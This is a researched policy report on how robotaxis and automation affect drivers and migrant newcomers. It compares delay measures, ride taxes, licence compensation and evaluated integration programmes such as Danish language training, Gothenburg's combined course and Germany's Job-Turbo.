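Uber used to fight unions, but now joins some of them in arguing for limits on robotaxis. *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the company wants every robotaxi operator to run a "hybrid network" that also uses human drivers. In New Jersey, its lobbyists have proposed that people drive at least 85% of each operator's rides during a three-year pilot.

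The rule would suit Uber well. Robotaxis provide less than 0.5% of its trips, and if the share is the same in New Jersey, Uber could raise it thirtyfold before reaching the limit. Waymo's usual service has no human drivers, so it would have to recruit them or offer its cars through a company that has them, such as Uber. Waymo says the rule is unnecessary because it already operates alongside human-driven services.

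Manny Pastreich, president of the service workers' union 32BJ SEIU, says pressure from Uber and labour has helped delay robotaxis, but he isn't counting on Uber's support to last. Uber has put more than $10 billion into vehicles and stakes in driverless-car companies, so it could profit from replacing drivers once it has secured its place in the market.

### Britain's permits and the GMB's demands

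Britain allows robotaxis under permits created by the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government brought forward the first commercial pilots to 2026, ahead of the full legal framework. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local taxi-licensing authority, which in the capital is Transport for London. The Act requires officials to consider what they could learn from a service about helping older and disabled passengers, but it doesn't require them to consider drivers' jobs.

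In June 2026 the British company Wayve said it would carry paying passengers in robotaxis that summer. On the same day, the GMB, a general union with members in the taxi trade, voted to demand a law protecting drivers from losing jobs and earnings. According to Morning Star's *More than 300,000 jobs at risk from robotaxis launching this summer* (2026), the union also wants a levy on operators to pay for a "just transition fund" for displaced workers, and a legal right to consultation before an employer automates tasks. The government hasn't agreed to these demands. A consultation right would help warehouse and call-centre staff more than self-employed drivers, who have no employer to consult them.

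The two sides use job figures that aren't comparable. The GMB conference heard that more than 300,000 private-hire drivers' jobs were at risk, but that figure appears to be a count of everyone who could be affected, not a forecast of job losses. *Driverless cars in London* (Lewis, 2026) cites the government's claim that driverless vehicles could create 40,000 jobs. Many of those could be in engineering or in other parts of the country, so a driver in east London can't assume one would replace his own.

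The London Assembly, which scrutinises the mayor, opened an inquiry into robotaxis on 9 June. Its topics include jobs, licensing, road safety and congestion, according to the Assembly's *The rise of Robotaxis in London* (2026). The Assembly can publish recommendations but can't grant or refuse permits.

### India and China

India's transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said in 2017 and again in 2023 that he would not allow driverless cars because they would take drivers' jobs. This was a minister's promise rather than an act of parliament, so a successor could abandon it.

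Chinese cities have mostly encouraged robotaxis, though there have been complaints. In Wuhan, where Baidu ran several hundred, a taxi company petitioned the transport authorities in 2024 to limit them, saying its drivers were losing income. The dispute wasn't specifically about people born abroad, which shows that resistance doesn't depend on drivers being migrants. But migrants who can't vote may have less influence on the outcome.

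### Taxing machines and rides

A robot tax would make companies pay for using machines in place of people. The main practical problem is defining what counts as a robot. A conveyor belt, a robotic arm and a program that assigns tasks can all reduce the number of warehouse workers, and a tax on only one of them would encourage companies to buy the others. In 2017 the European Parliament rejected a proposal for such a tax. South Korea's policy of the same year, which people often call the first robot tax, only reduced a tax break for companies that invest in automation.

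Economists disagree about whether a robot tax is worthwhile. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, built a model in which older workers in routine jobs can't change occupation but young people can choose one freely. The best policy in the model is to tax robots until the older workers retire. Migration complicates the case for ending the tax, because a 35-year-old who arrives without recognised qualifications has about as little choice of occupation as the older workers in the model, and others like her will keep arriving.

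Driverless rides are much easier to tax because operators record every trip. San Francisco already taxes them under a measure voters approved in 2019. The tax, which also applies to Uber and Lyft rides, is up to 3.25% of the fare, and the revenue goes to public transport and street safety rather than to drivers.

A small charge won't slow the spread of robotaxis. Waymo's cars drive almost half their miles in California empty, so Washington's charge of 7.5 cents a mile would have come to about 14 cents for each mile with a passenger. The projected robotaxi fare is $1 a mile, compared with about $3.25 for a human driver. A city would have to charge more than $2 a mile to close that gap, and passengers would pay most of it. A ride tax is therefore better suited to raising money than to protecting jobs.

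### Who received money when Uber arrived

When ride-hailing apps reduced the value of taxi licences, several governments compensated the owners. In New York, the price of a medallion, the permit for a yellow taxi, had passed $1 million by 2014. Many drivers, most of them migrants, had borrowed heavily to buy one before the price collapsed. After a hunger strike in 2021, the city reached a deal with the New York Taxi Workers Alliance and Marblegate, the largest lender.

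The deal cut eligible medallion loans to $170,000 and capped payments at $1,122 a month. The city granted $30,000 per loan and guaranteed the remaining balance. For an owner who owed $500,000, the city paid $30,000, the lender wrote off $300,000, and the owner still owed $170,000. Drivers who rented a taxi by the shift had no medallion loan, so they got nothing from the deal.

In Australia, New South Wales first paid taxi licence owners A$20,000 per licence, for up to two licences, and later added A$150,000 for each Sydney licence. Passengers covered the cost through a levy of about A$1 a trip on taxi and app rides. Quebec also compensated owners when it abolished taxi permits in 2019, and charged passengers 90 cents a ride to help fund the compensation. The Australian payments went to all licence owners, including investors who had never driven, but not to the drivers who rented from them.

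In one of the few exceptions, Uber agreed in 2024 to pay A$271.8 million to settle an Australian class action over its arrival in the market. Drivers as well as licence owners could take part. The money covered past losses, and only people who had already been in the trade could claim.

Licences are easy to compensate for because each has an owner and used to have a market price. Most app drivers have no permit that robotaxis could make worthless, so the same approach would give them little. A fund could instead use the apps' trip records to pay drivers according to how much they had worked in, say, the previous two years. It would still exclude people who would have started driving soon, because they would have no trip records.

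### The case for delay

The best argument for delaying robotaxis is that the gains are spread over many passengers, while the losses fall on fairly few drivers, many with little savings. Someone who owes money on a car can't easily take six months off to retrain. Many who leave the trade may not find other work, as happened after Uber arrived. With more time, older drivers can retire and younger ones can finish a course before their fares disappear. Cities can also see what happens in San Francisco before they decide.

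Slowing automation helps workers only if they use the extra time to train for other work. A driver who expects to lose his income in 2030 may still have no money for classes in 2027. Delay might also keep some newcomers away from training, as delivery work seems to have done in Austria, unless the delay comes with courses they can afford to attend.

### The case against delay

Road safety is the most serious objection. In July 2026 researchers at Hunter College in New York, led by the former city traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz, reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's for-hire vehicles. They retracted the report after Waymo pointed out significant flaws. The revised version found 62% fewer crashes with an injury and 87% fewer with a serious injury or death (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). Schwartz, a leading sceptic of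 robotaxis, had no obvious motive to favour Waymo.

If that comparison holds, robotaxis would be involved in 38 injury crashes over the distance in which for-hire cars are involved in 100. But Waymo has never run a driverless service in New York, so its record comes from other cities, with different streets and weather. Federal investigators are also looking into a Waymo car that struck a child near a California school, and the company's cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses in Austin. Robotaxis that replace bus journeys or drive around empty add traffic, which offsets some of the benefit.

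Delay also hurts passengers. Some blind people say drivers turn them away because of their guide dogs, which a robotaxi wouldn't do. Cheaper rides could help migrants too, including cleaners and warehouse workers whose shifts end after the last bus. At the fares above, a five-mile trip home would cost about $5 instead of $16.

Opponents of delay also argue that it protects people who already have the job at the expense of everyone else. That is true of a cap on all taxis, like Norway's before 2020, but less true of a limit on robotaxis alone, which also preserves work for people who haven't started driving yet.

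### Newcomers who haven't started driving yet

A simple model can show how much each measure would help future drivers. Suppose a city has enough work for 5,000 drivers. Each year 10% of them leave, and newcomers normally replace them. Robotaxis could take over the work of 400 drivers a year, and the total number of rides stays the same:

| Policy | Drivers after three years | Newcomers who get in over three years |
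| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3,800 | 180 |
| Three-year ban, or a human required in every car | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| Cap on robotaxis, at the work of 400 drivers | 4,600 | 1,020 |
| People must drive 85% of all rides | 4,250 | 635 |
| Compensation or retraining for displaced drivers only | 3,800 | 180 |

With no policy, the trade shrinks by almost a quarter but nobody is forced out, as in the earlier warehouse example. A fund for displaced drivers would therefore pay nobody, though 1,320 newcomers would have lost the chance to become drivers. In a real city, some drivers would be forced out and others would earn less, so the fund would be of some use, but it still wouldn't create any openings.

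The ban helps newcomers most, but only while it lasts. If it ends after three years, the same decline begins in the fourth, when the 1,500 people who became drivers during the ban may still owe money on their cars. A cap or quota lets fewer newcomers become drivers but gives the city more warning of a decline. Both leave some room for a safer and cheaper service to grow, and a city can tighten or loosen them as it learns what happens to drivers.

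If the city spent ride tax revenue on language courses or training open to any newcomer, the money could reach people who have never worked as drivers. None of the proposals described here does this. Washington's bill reserved its retraining money for displaced drivers, and the GMB's fund would also go to workers the technology had replaced.

Rules that make companies hire the drivers they displace could make it harder for new migrants to find work. If a robotaxi depot has 100 cleaning and charging jobs and must offer them first to former drivers, a migrant who arrived last month will have to wait until the drivers have turned the jobs down.

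## Policies that help newcomers into other work

Existing programmes for newcomers looking for a first job teach the language, arrange work placements, help with applications, recognise foreign qualifications or pay part of a wage. Governments designed nearly all of them to raise employment among refugees, not to deal with automation, and most evaluations come from years when entry jobs were fairly easy to find. The results of those evaluations may not hold in a city where robotaxis and warehouse robots have taken many of those jobs.

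### Extra language lessons in Denmark

A Danish reform let refugees who received protection on or after 1 January 1999 take up to 430 more hours of Danish lessons than those who received it earlier. It also gave them better teachers and three years to complete their lessons instead of one and a half. *Language Training and Refugees' Integration* (Arendt, Bolvig and colleagues, 2020) used a regression discontinuity design to compare refugees on either side of that date. Many had applied for asylum before anyone proposed the reform, and the two groups were alike in age, family and country of origin, so access to the extra lessons was close to random.

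The later group took 200 to 250 more hours of lessons on average, on top of about 980. Over the next 18 years they earned about $2,500 a year more than the earlier group, an increase of 34%. The percentage is large partly because the earlier group worked only 18% of a full-time year on average. The lessons raised that share by about 4 percentage points, though this estimate is less certain than the one for earnings.

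The gains appeared only from the fifth year, after the courses had ended. Refugees who had more lessons moved into jobs that involved more talking and less manual work, particularly in care, and the younger ones more often went on to Danish education. The extra teaching cost about $2,800 per refugee, while the additional earnings were worth $35,200 in present value. Including tax revenue and welfare savings, the returns were about 15 times the cost, or twice the cost if the extra education is also included.

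The same reform cut benefits for one year for refugees who were over 25 or had children. The cut didn't get more of them into work. It reduced their disposable income by 22%, and the share charged with shoplifting that year rose by nine percentage points.

Studies from other countries give mixed support. Arendt and colleagues describe a Finnish reform of 1997 that shifted immigrants from job-search programmes to language courses. The reform raised their earnings by 47% over ten years but did not increase the share in work. In France, 100 hours of lessons made immigrants more likely to have or seek a job, but had no clear effect on employment or even on their French. The French courses were much less ambitious than the Danish ones.

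The Danish result probably depends on which jobs are available. Earnings rose for refugees the authorities had placed in towns and cities, but not for those in rural areas, where fewer jobs reward good Danish. Among jobs that reward language skills, care work is growing but customer service is highly exposed to AI. The delay is also a problem, because someone who starts a course in 2026 might not benefit until 2031, when different jobs may be open to them.

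### Four Danish policies compared

Foged, Hasager and Peri (2022), in *Comparing the Effects of Policies for the Labor Market Integration of Refugees*, used the same definitions of employment and earnings to compare the language reform with three other Danish policies. They estimated how much more each refugee earned over 15 years:

| Policy | Extra earnings per refugee (present value) | Cost to the state per refugee |
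| --- | --- | --- |
| More language teaching, from 1999 | $30,045 | About $2,800 |
| Lower benefits, from 2002 | $9,706 | Saves $34,632 |
| First home in an area where more immigrants work | $6,623 | Probably little |
| Matching with jobs that employers struggle to fill, 2013–2016 | $1,456 (first year only) | Probably little |

Refugees earned only about 28 cents more for each dollar of benefits they lost. Language teaching seemed to help women more than men, and speakers of languages very unlike Danish more than others, though these differences could be due to chance.

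For the third policy, the comparison is between refugees first housed in the quarter of municipalities where the fewest non-Western immigrants had jobs and those first housed in the quarter where the most did. The second group benefited mainly because they were more likely to still live in a strong local labour market years later. If an area is strong because of its warehouses, automation could reverse the advantage after refugees settle there. The fourth policy depends even more directly on current vacancies, although a job centre can target other occupations as demand changes.

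### Work first

A work-first policy pushes newcomers into any job quickly, ahead of language courses or training. Before October 2016, Danish job centres considered only about 5% of newly arrived refugees ready for work, mostly because the rest spoke no Danish. New rules that month required the centres to treat everyone as ready on arrival. Refugees had to look for jobs straight away and start on-the-job training within a month, for at least 15 hours a week. The training could be a subsidised job or an internship of up to 13 weeks, during which the refugee received benefits instead of a wage. Language classes were supposed to continue alongside the training.

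Arendt (2020), in *Labor market effects of a work-first policy for refugees*, compared refugees and family members who arrived in the nine months before the change with those who arrived in the nine months after, 9,250 people in all. This evidence is weaker than the language study's, because the Danish economy was also improving. Arendt adjusted for that, and found no similar gain among Danes on benefits, whom the new policy didn't cover.

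A year after arrival, the share of men who had worked was about 10 percentage points higher. But they worked few hours, and the effect on their earnings was gone after 15 months. They were as likely to receive benefits as before. They spent about two weeks less in classroom training during the first year, although more single men enrolled in further education. Women gained little or nothing, possibly because job centres arranged almost no extra on-the-job training for them.

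*Trade-offs between work-first and language-first strategies for refugees* (Arendt and Bolvig, 2023) compared municipalities and found that refugees did better at first in those that emphasised early work, but the advantage was temporary. Refugees in these municipalities also spent less time in language courses, completed lower levels and got worse grades.

This policy seems the least likely to work when entry jobs are scarce. It gets people to apply sooner but doesn't create jobs. A warehouse that has stopped hiring may also have little reason to take interns. Refugees could then miss class time without getting the short-lived benefit of an early job.

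### Language, practice and job search in Gothenburg

In Gothenburg, the employment service, the city and a municipal housing company combined intensive language teaching with work. Participants spent three months in class for close to 40 hours a week, compared with the usual 15 hours of Swedish. For the next six months, they did work practice three days a week and studied on the other two. Their supervisors did not speak their native language, so participants had to use Swedish. Finally, caseworkers helped them find a job.

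Dahlberg, Egebark and colleagues (2022), in *Labor Market Integration of Refugees*, tested the programme with a randomised trial. In April 2017 the city had 140 eligible refugees, all with less than a high-school education, and a random half were offered a place. In the first year after the programme, about 30% of those offered a place had a job in any given month, compared with about 15% of those not offered one. Of the 70 offered a place, 44 accepted. If the offer had no effect on those who refused, the programme raised employment among participants by about 24 percentage points. It cost 27,000 Swedish kronor per participant, or about €2,800.

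The same economists followed the refugees for several more years in *Long-run integration of refugees* (Dahlberg, Egebark and Vikman, 2023). They found that the effect lasted about three years, until the control group caught up at an employment rate of 45% to 50%. A gain of 15 percentage points over three years adds up to five extra months of work per person offered a place, a good return for the price. The effect faded quickly for women and lasted longer for men. Better Swedish explained less than a tenth of the effect in the first year but about 40% of it up to three years after the programme. In a later survey, participants didn't feel more socially integrated than the control group.

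The control group caught up because ordinary entry jobs were eventually available to them. If those jobs became scarce, participants might keep their advantage for much longer. But some participants might get jobs that other newcomers would otherwise have had, and with only 44 participants in a large city, the trial couldn't detect this.

In a French experiment published in 2013, Crépon and colleagues randomly varied how many young graduates in each area received help finding a job. Those who got help found stable work more often, but partly by taking jobs that graduates without help would otherwise have got. This displacement was greater where jobs were scarce.

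### Job-search help in Germany

Migrants who don't know which employers are hiring, or how to approach them, may benefit from a go-between. In Battisti, Giesing and Laurentsyeva's *Can job search assistance improve the labour market integration of refugees?*, a non-profit organisation found suitable vacancies and sent employers the CVs of a random half of the refugees in the study. Battisti and colleagues point out that this changes what employers and refugees know about each other without changing the refugees' skills.

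The study found no detectable effect after six months. After twelve months, employment was 13 percentage points higher according to the 2018 working paper, though the published version describes the result for the full group as only marginally significant. People with little education or an uncertain residence status gained the most.

Germany later tried job-search help on a very large scale with its Job-Turbo programme, which began in 2023. Refugees first take a basic language course. Caseworkers then meet them more often and put them in touch with employers, and the refugees can get further training later. The OECD's *Recent developments in migrant integration policy* reports that around 200,000 refugees have found work through the programme. That total includes people who would have found work anyway.

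*Refugee labor market integration at scale* (2026) gives a better estimate by applying the difference-in-differences method, described earlier for freelance translators, to 23 months of employment-office records. The rate at which unemployed Ukrainians moved into jobs nearly doubled, mostly without wage subsidies, and more of the jobs lasted. Refugees from eight other countries also gained, but the gains were mainly among men and in low-skilled work.

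Doubling that rate less than doubles the number of people who find jobs within a year. If 2% of unemployed refugees normally find work each month, about 21% will have done so after a year. At 4% a month, the share is about 39%.

The study found no sign that the programme made Germans or other immigrants less likely to find jobs, and the programme worked in regions with strong and weak labour markets. This makes it more promising than the Danish work-first policy when jobs are scarce. But many of the refugees outside the Ukrainian group found the kind of low-skilled job that may disappear, which would leave caseworkers with fewer vacancies to match people with.

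The Netherlands has included job-search training in its civic integration programme since 2015. *Job support for migrants*, from the research institute ISER at the University of Essex, suggests that practical, job-oriented help can improve migrants' prospects.

### Recognising foreign qualifications

Recognising migrants' foreign qualifications lets them skip the entry job. *Occupational Recognition and Immigrant Labor Market Outcomes* (Brücker, Glitz and colleagues, 2021) linked a German survey to employment records to follow immigrants each month before, during and after they applied for recognition. Three years after Germany recognised their qualifications, immigrants were 24.5 percentage points more likely to have a job than the control group, and earned 19.8% more per hour.

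These are the largest employment gains in this section, but the people who apply may be those with the most to gain. For example, an engineer might apply only after an employer has shown interest. Tracking people from before they apply accounts for stable differences between them, such as ability, but not for the timing of their applications.

According to Brücker and colleagues, the employment gain came largely from regulated occupations, such as nursing, which people may do only with an approved qualification. Recognition of foreign qualifications is therefore the measure most likely to keep its value as entry jobs shrink. Hospitals need qualified nurses even if warehouses automate, and the law requires a human to do the job.

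Recognising foreign qualifications could greatly improve the career of a doctor who would otherwise drive a taxi, but it helps only people who have qualifications. In the Gothenburg trial, 90% of the refugees had no formal education beyond elementary school.

### Wage subsidies in the Nordic countries

A wage subsidy makes it cheaper for an employer to find out how well a newcomer does the job. Arendt summarises a 2009 Danish study by Clausen and colleagues, which found that refugees in subsidised jobs moved from benefits to supporting themselves sooner. Other kinds of on-the-job training had no such effect. However, caseworkers chose each refugee's support based on how employable they thought the refugee was, and employers then chose whom to take. The study's adjustments may not fully remove the effect of this selection.

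Sweden has used several such subsidies, and since 2024 it has also had "establishment jobs". For up to two years, the employer pays part of a newcomer's wage and the state pays the rest directly to the worker. The shift from training to subsidised low-paid jobs may be one reason fewer migrants there moved up from the lowest-paid work, as described earlier.

A hiring subsidy can cost much more per new job than the amount paid per hire. Suppose a government pays $8,000 for each of 100 hires. Employers would have hired 60 of these people anyway, and another 25 get jobs that would have gone to other applicants. Only 15 jobs are new, so each new job costs about $53,000. Subsidizing the 25 hires who displaced other applicants may still be worthwhile if they are newcomers who would otherwise never have had a chance at a job.

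Subsidies could become more useful when entry jobs are scarce, because fewer of the workers would have been hired without them. The Danish research on robots and migration found that cheaper labour also reduces the incentive to buy machines. But the effect may end with the payments, and a subsidised year in a job that is about to disappear does little to help someone find later work. A year in care or building repair would be safer than one in a warehouse that is installing robots.

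### Retraining and wage insurance after a job loss

Migrants who have worked for years and then lose their jobs need different help. The best-studied programme for such workers is US Trade Adjustment Assistance, which funded retraining and longer unemployment benefits for people who lost their jobs to imports or offshoring. Congress let it lapse in July 2022.

The evidence on the training is mixed. A government-funded evaluation in 2012 matched participants with similar unemployed people and found that participants still earned less in the fourth year. In 2018 the economist Benjamin Hyman studied applicants whose approval depended partly on luck, because some officials approved applications more readily than others. He found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the annual gain had faded by the end.

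The programme also offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over. If they took a lower-paid job, the government paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one, up to $10,000 over two years. In 2024, Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared workers just old enough to qualify with those slightly too young. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more over the following years, mainly because they spent less time without a job. The government recovered the cost through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments.

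Migrants with permission to work could take part in the program, and English lessons could count as training. But workers needed about six months in the affected job, which excluded many newcomers. Self-employed drivers didn't qualify, and people who lost their jobs to automation qualified only if trade was also a cause. The main results don't separate migrants from native-born workers, so they don't show which group benefited more. In Europe, immigrants receive less professional training than other workers, according to Apolitical, a news site for public officials.

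Wage insurance might suit displaced migrants, since the German research found that their next job pays less than that of their native-born former colleagues. But it could harm newcomers who have not yet found a first job. If the government tops up the wages of former call-centre agents who become cleaners, more people will compete with newcomers for cleaning jobs, and newcomers could not claim the top-up themselves because they have no previous local wage to insure. Retraining carries less of this risk if there is demand for the new skills, because displaced workers can then leave the competition for entry jobs.

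### Faster recognition and tighter rules

Many members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, made it quicker to recognise foreign qualifications in 2024 and early 2025, according to an OECD review. Norway now assesses some within five working days, and a digital application process in Belgium has cut waiting times from months to weeks. Since March 2024, migrants in Germany have been able to start work in their profession while recognition is under way, if their employer agrees to support them. The Canadian provinces of Ontario and British Columbia have stopped many professions from requiring Canadian work experience.

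Some schemes also help people without formal diplomas. Austria lets them show their skills in a practical test, and France can award a full or partial diploma for work experience. Mechanics who learned the trade in a family garage could use such schemes to get into repair work, which may take longer to automate than driving.

At the same time, some governments have asked more of newcomers. Germany's Job-Turbo uses binding integration plans and makes benefits conditional on following them. The Flemish government in Belgium wants newcomers to participate more in its integration programme and is offering them more guidance. In October 2024, Finland raised the period of residence needed for citizenship from five to eight years, and it plans a stricter test of applicants' finances. The Dutch government has proposed raising its requirement from five years to ten.

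Financial tests are harder to pass when entry jobs are scarce. A refugee in Finland whose warehouse hours fall could miss the income requirement through no fault of their own. Similarly, requiring people to apply for jobs to receive benefits makes sense only if there are suitable jobs to apply for.

### AI in integration services

Governments also use AI to help newcomers. According to the OECD, Finland uses it in online language courses, and Sweden has tried career-guidance chatbots in several languages. The Flemish employment service has a system that compares the skills in people's CVs with those in job advertisements. This could help applicants who have the skills employers need but diplomas they don't recognise. In Denmark, a program predicts which jobseekers will be unemployed for more than 26 weeks. Jobseekers can choose whether to use it, and caseworkers still decide what help to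 offer.

Since 2020, Switzerland has piloted GeoMatch, a program that recommends where to settle refugees by learning from how earlier arrivals fared in each canton. It could help more refugees start in a strong labour market, which had lasting benefits in Denmark. But because it relies on past outcomes, if many refugees used to find warehouse jobs in one canton, the program might keep recommending that canton for some time after the jobs had gone.

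The OECD warns that such tools can reproduce the bias in historical data, become outdated quickly and exclude people with poor digital skills. It describes what the tools do but doesn't estimate how many more migrants find work because of them. It also treats AI mainly as a way to deliver services, and doesn't discuss how AI might affect the jobs newcomers are looking for.

### Joining integration and employment policy

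In 2018, Migration Policy Institute Europe's *Reducing pain of job market revolution requires joint action* presented a report by Meghan Benton and Liam Patuzzi on how the labour market might change by 2028. They argued that governments should run joint programmes for newcomers and workers displaced by automation, since both groups need to retrain and find a way into an unfamiliar occupation.

Proposals have included personal training accounts for all workers, help for freelancers to even out their income and save for retirement, and a minimum basic income. The possible futures described alongside them include a polarised society that offers migrants little but insecure work and one in which migrants with business ideas do well.

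Benton told Apolitical that everyone else could learn from integration programmes. Swedish fast tracks, for example, had cut the time refugees needed to qualify for certain professions by several years. But she said that integration officials rarely had enough influence to change policy in other departments.

Governments have since adopted parts of this agenda. EU countries agreed in 2022 to recommend individual training accounts, though each country decides whether to create them. An EU directive of 2024 makes it easier for people who work through apps to claim the rights of employees, and countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Finland didn't extend its basic-income experiment beyond 2018. Since 2025, Finnish municipalities have had a greater role in integration and employment, which is close to the joint approach that Benton and Patuzzi wanted.

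Belgium, Canada, Germany, Luxembourg and Spain are tying integration more closely to vacancies in fields such as care, skilled trades and IT, usually because of a shortage of workers rather than a shortage of entry jobs. An EU review in June 2025 found progress in recognising skills, but also lasting gaps. The OECD's account of these reforms contains no plan for newcomers if automation removes their usual first jobs. This may be partly because few people have studied the question. In 2020 the Migration Policy Institute noted that American research on the future of work had largely overlooked immigrants and their children.

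### A job now or training first

Supporters of fast entry argue that people lose skills, confidence and motivation while they wait. Research supports this, finding that asylum seekers who faced longer legal bans on work had lower employment for years afterwards. A job also provides income immediately, and not everyone learns well in a classroom.

Supporters of longer investment can point to how long its gains last and to the results for women. The Danish language reform raised earnings for at least 18 years, while the effect of work-first on earnings was gone after 15 months. Women gained little from the Danish work-first policy and only briefly from the Gothenburg programme, but they seem to have gained more than men from language teaching. The Austrian evidence on delivery jobs described earlier also favours training for the average refugee, though not for the youngest or for those who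 had waited longest for asylum.

The two approaches can be combined. Gothenburg's participants got more language teaching than the control group and also found work sooner. The Danish work-first policy was also meant to combine them, but men's work placements took time away from their classes. The results may differ because Gothenburg put intensive teaching first and then kept two days a week free for study.

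Automation changes the choice mainly by changing what people give up when they study. In an invented example, an entry job pays $24,000 a year, and a one-year full-time course costs the state $3,000. The course later raises pay by $3,000 a year compared with an entry job that leads nowhere. If the entry job would itself have raised later pay by $1,000 a year, the advantage of the course is only $2,000. Assuming that everyone who finishes the course finds work at once, it takes this long to repay the lost wages and the teaching:

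| Situation | Lost wages and teaching | Yearly advantage of the course | Time to pay off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry job available at once, leads to better pay | $27,000 | $2,000 | 13.5 years |
| Entry job available at once, leads nowhere | $27,000 | $3,000 | 9 years |
| Entry job only after nine months of searching, leads nowhere | $9,000 | $3,000 | 3 years |
| The same, but automation also affects the jobs the course leads to | $9,000 | $1,000 | 9 years |

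When entry jobs are scarce, newcomers give up little income by studying for a year, because they would have spent most of that year unemployed. They also give up less when automation removes the better jobs that an entry job used to lead to. But the last row shows that a course preparing people for office work or customer service could take as long to pay off as it did when entry jobs were plentiful.

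Newcomers also bear most of the cost of training, so free teaching may not be enough without a living allowance. A course that takes nine years to pay off can still suit a 25-year-old, but a 60-year-old driver probably can't wait that long and might be better served by a subsidised job that starts next month.
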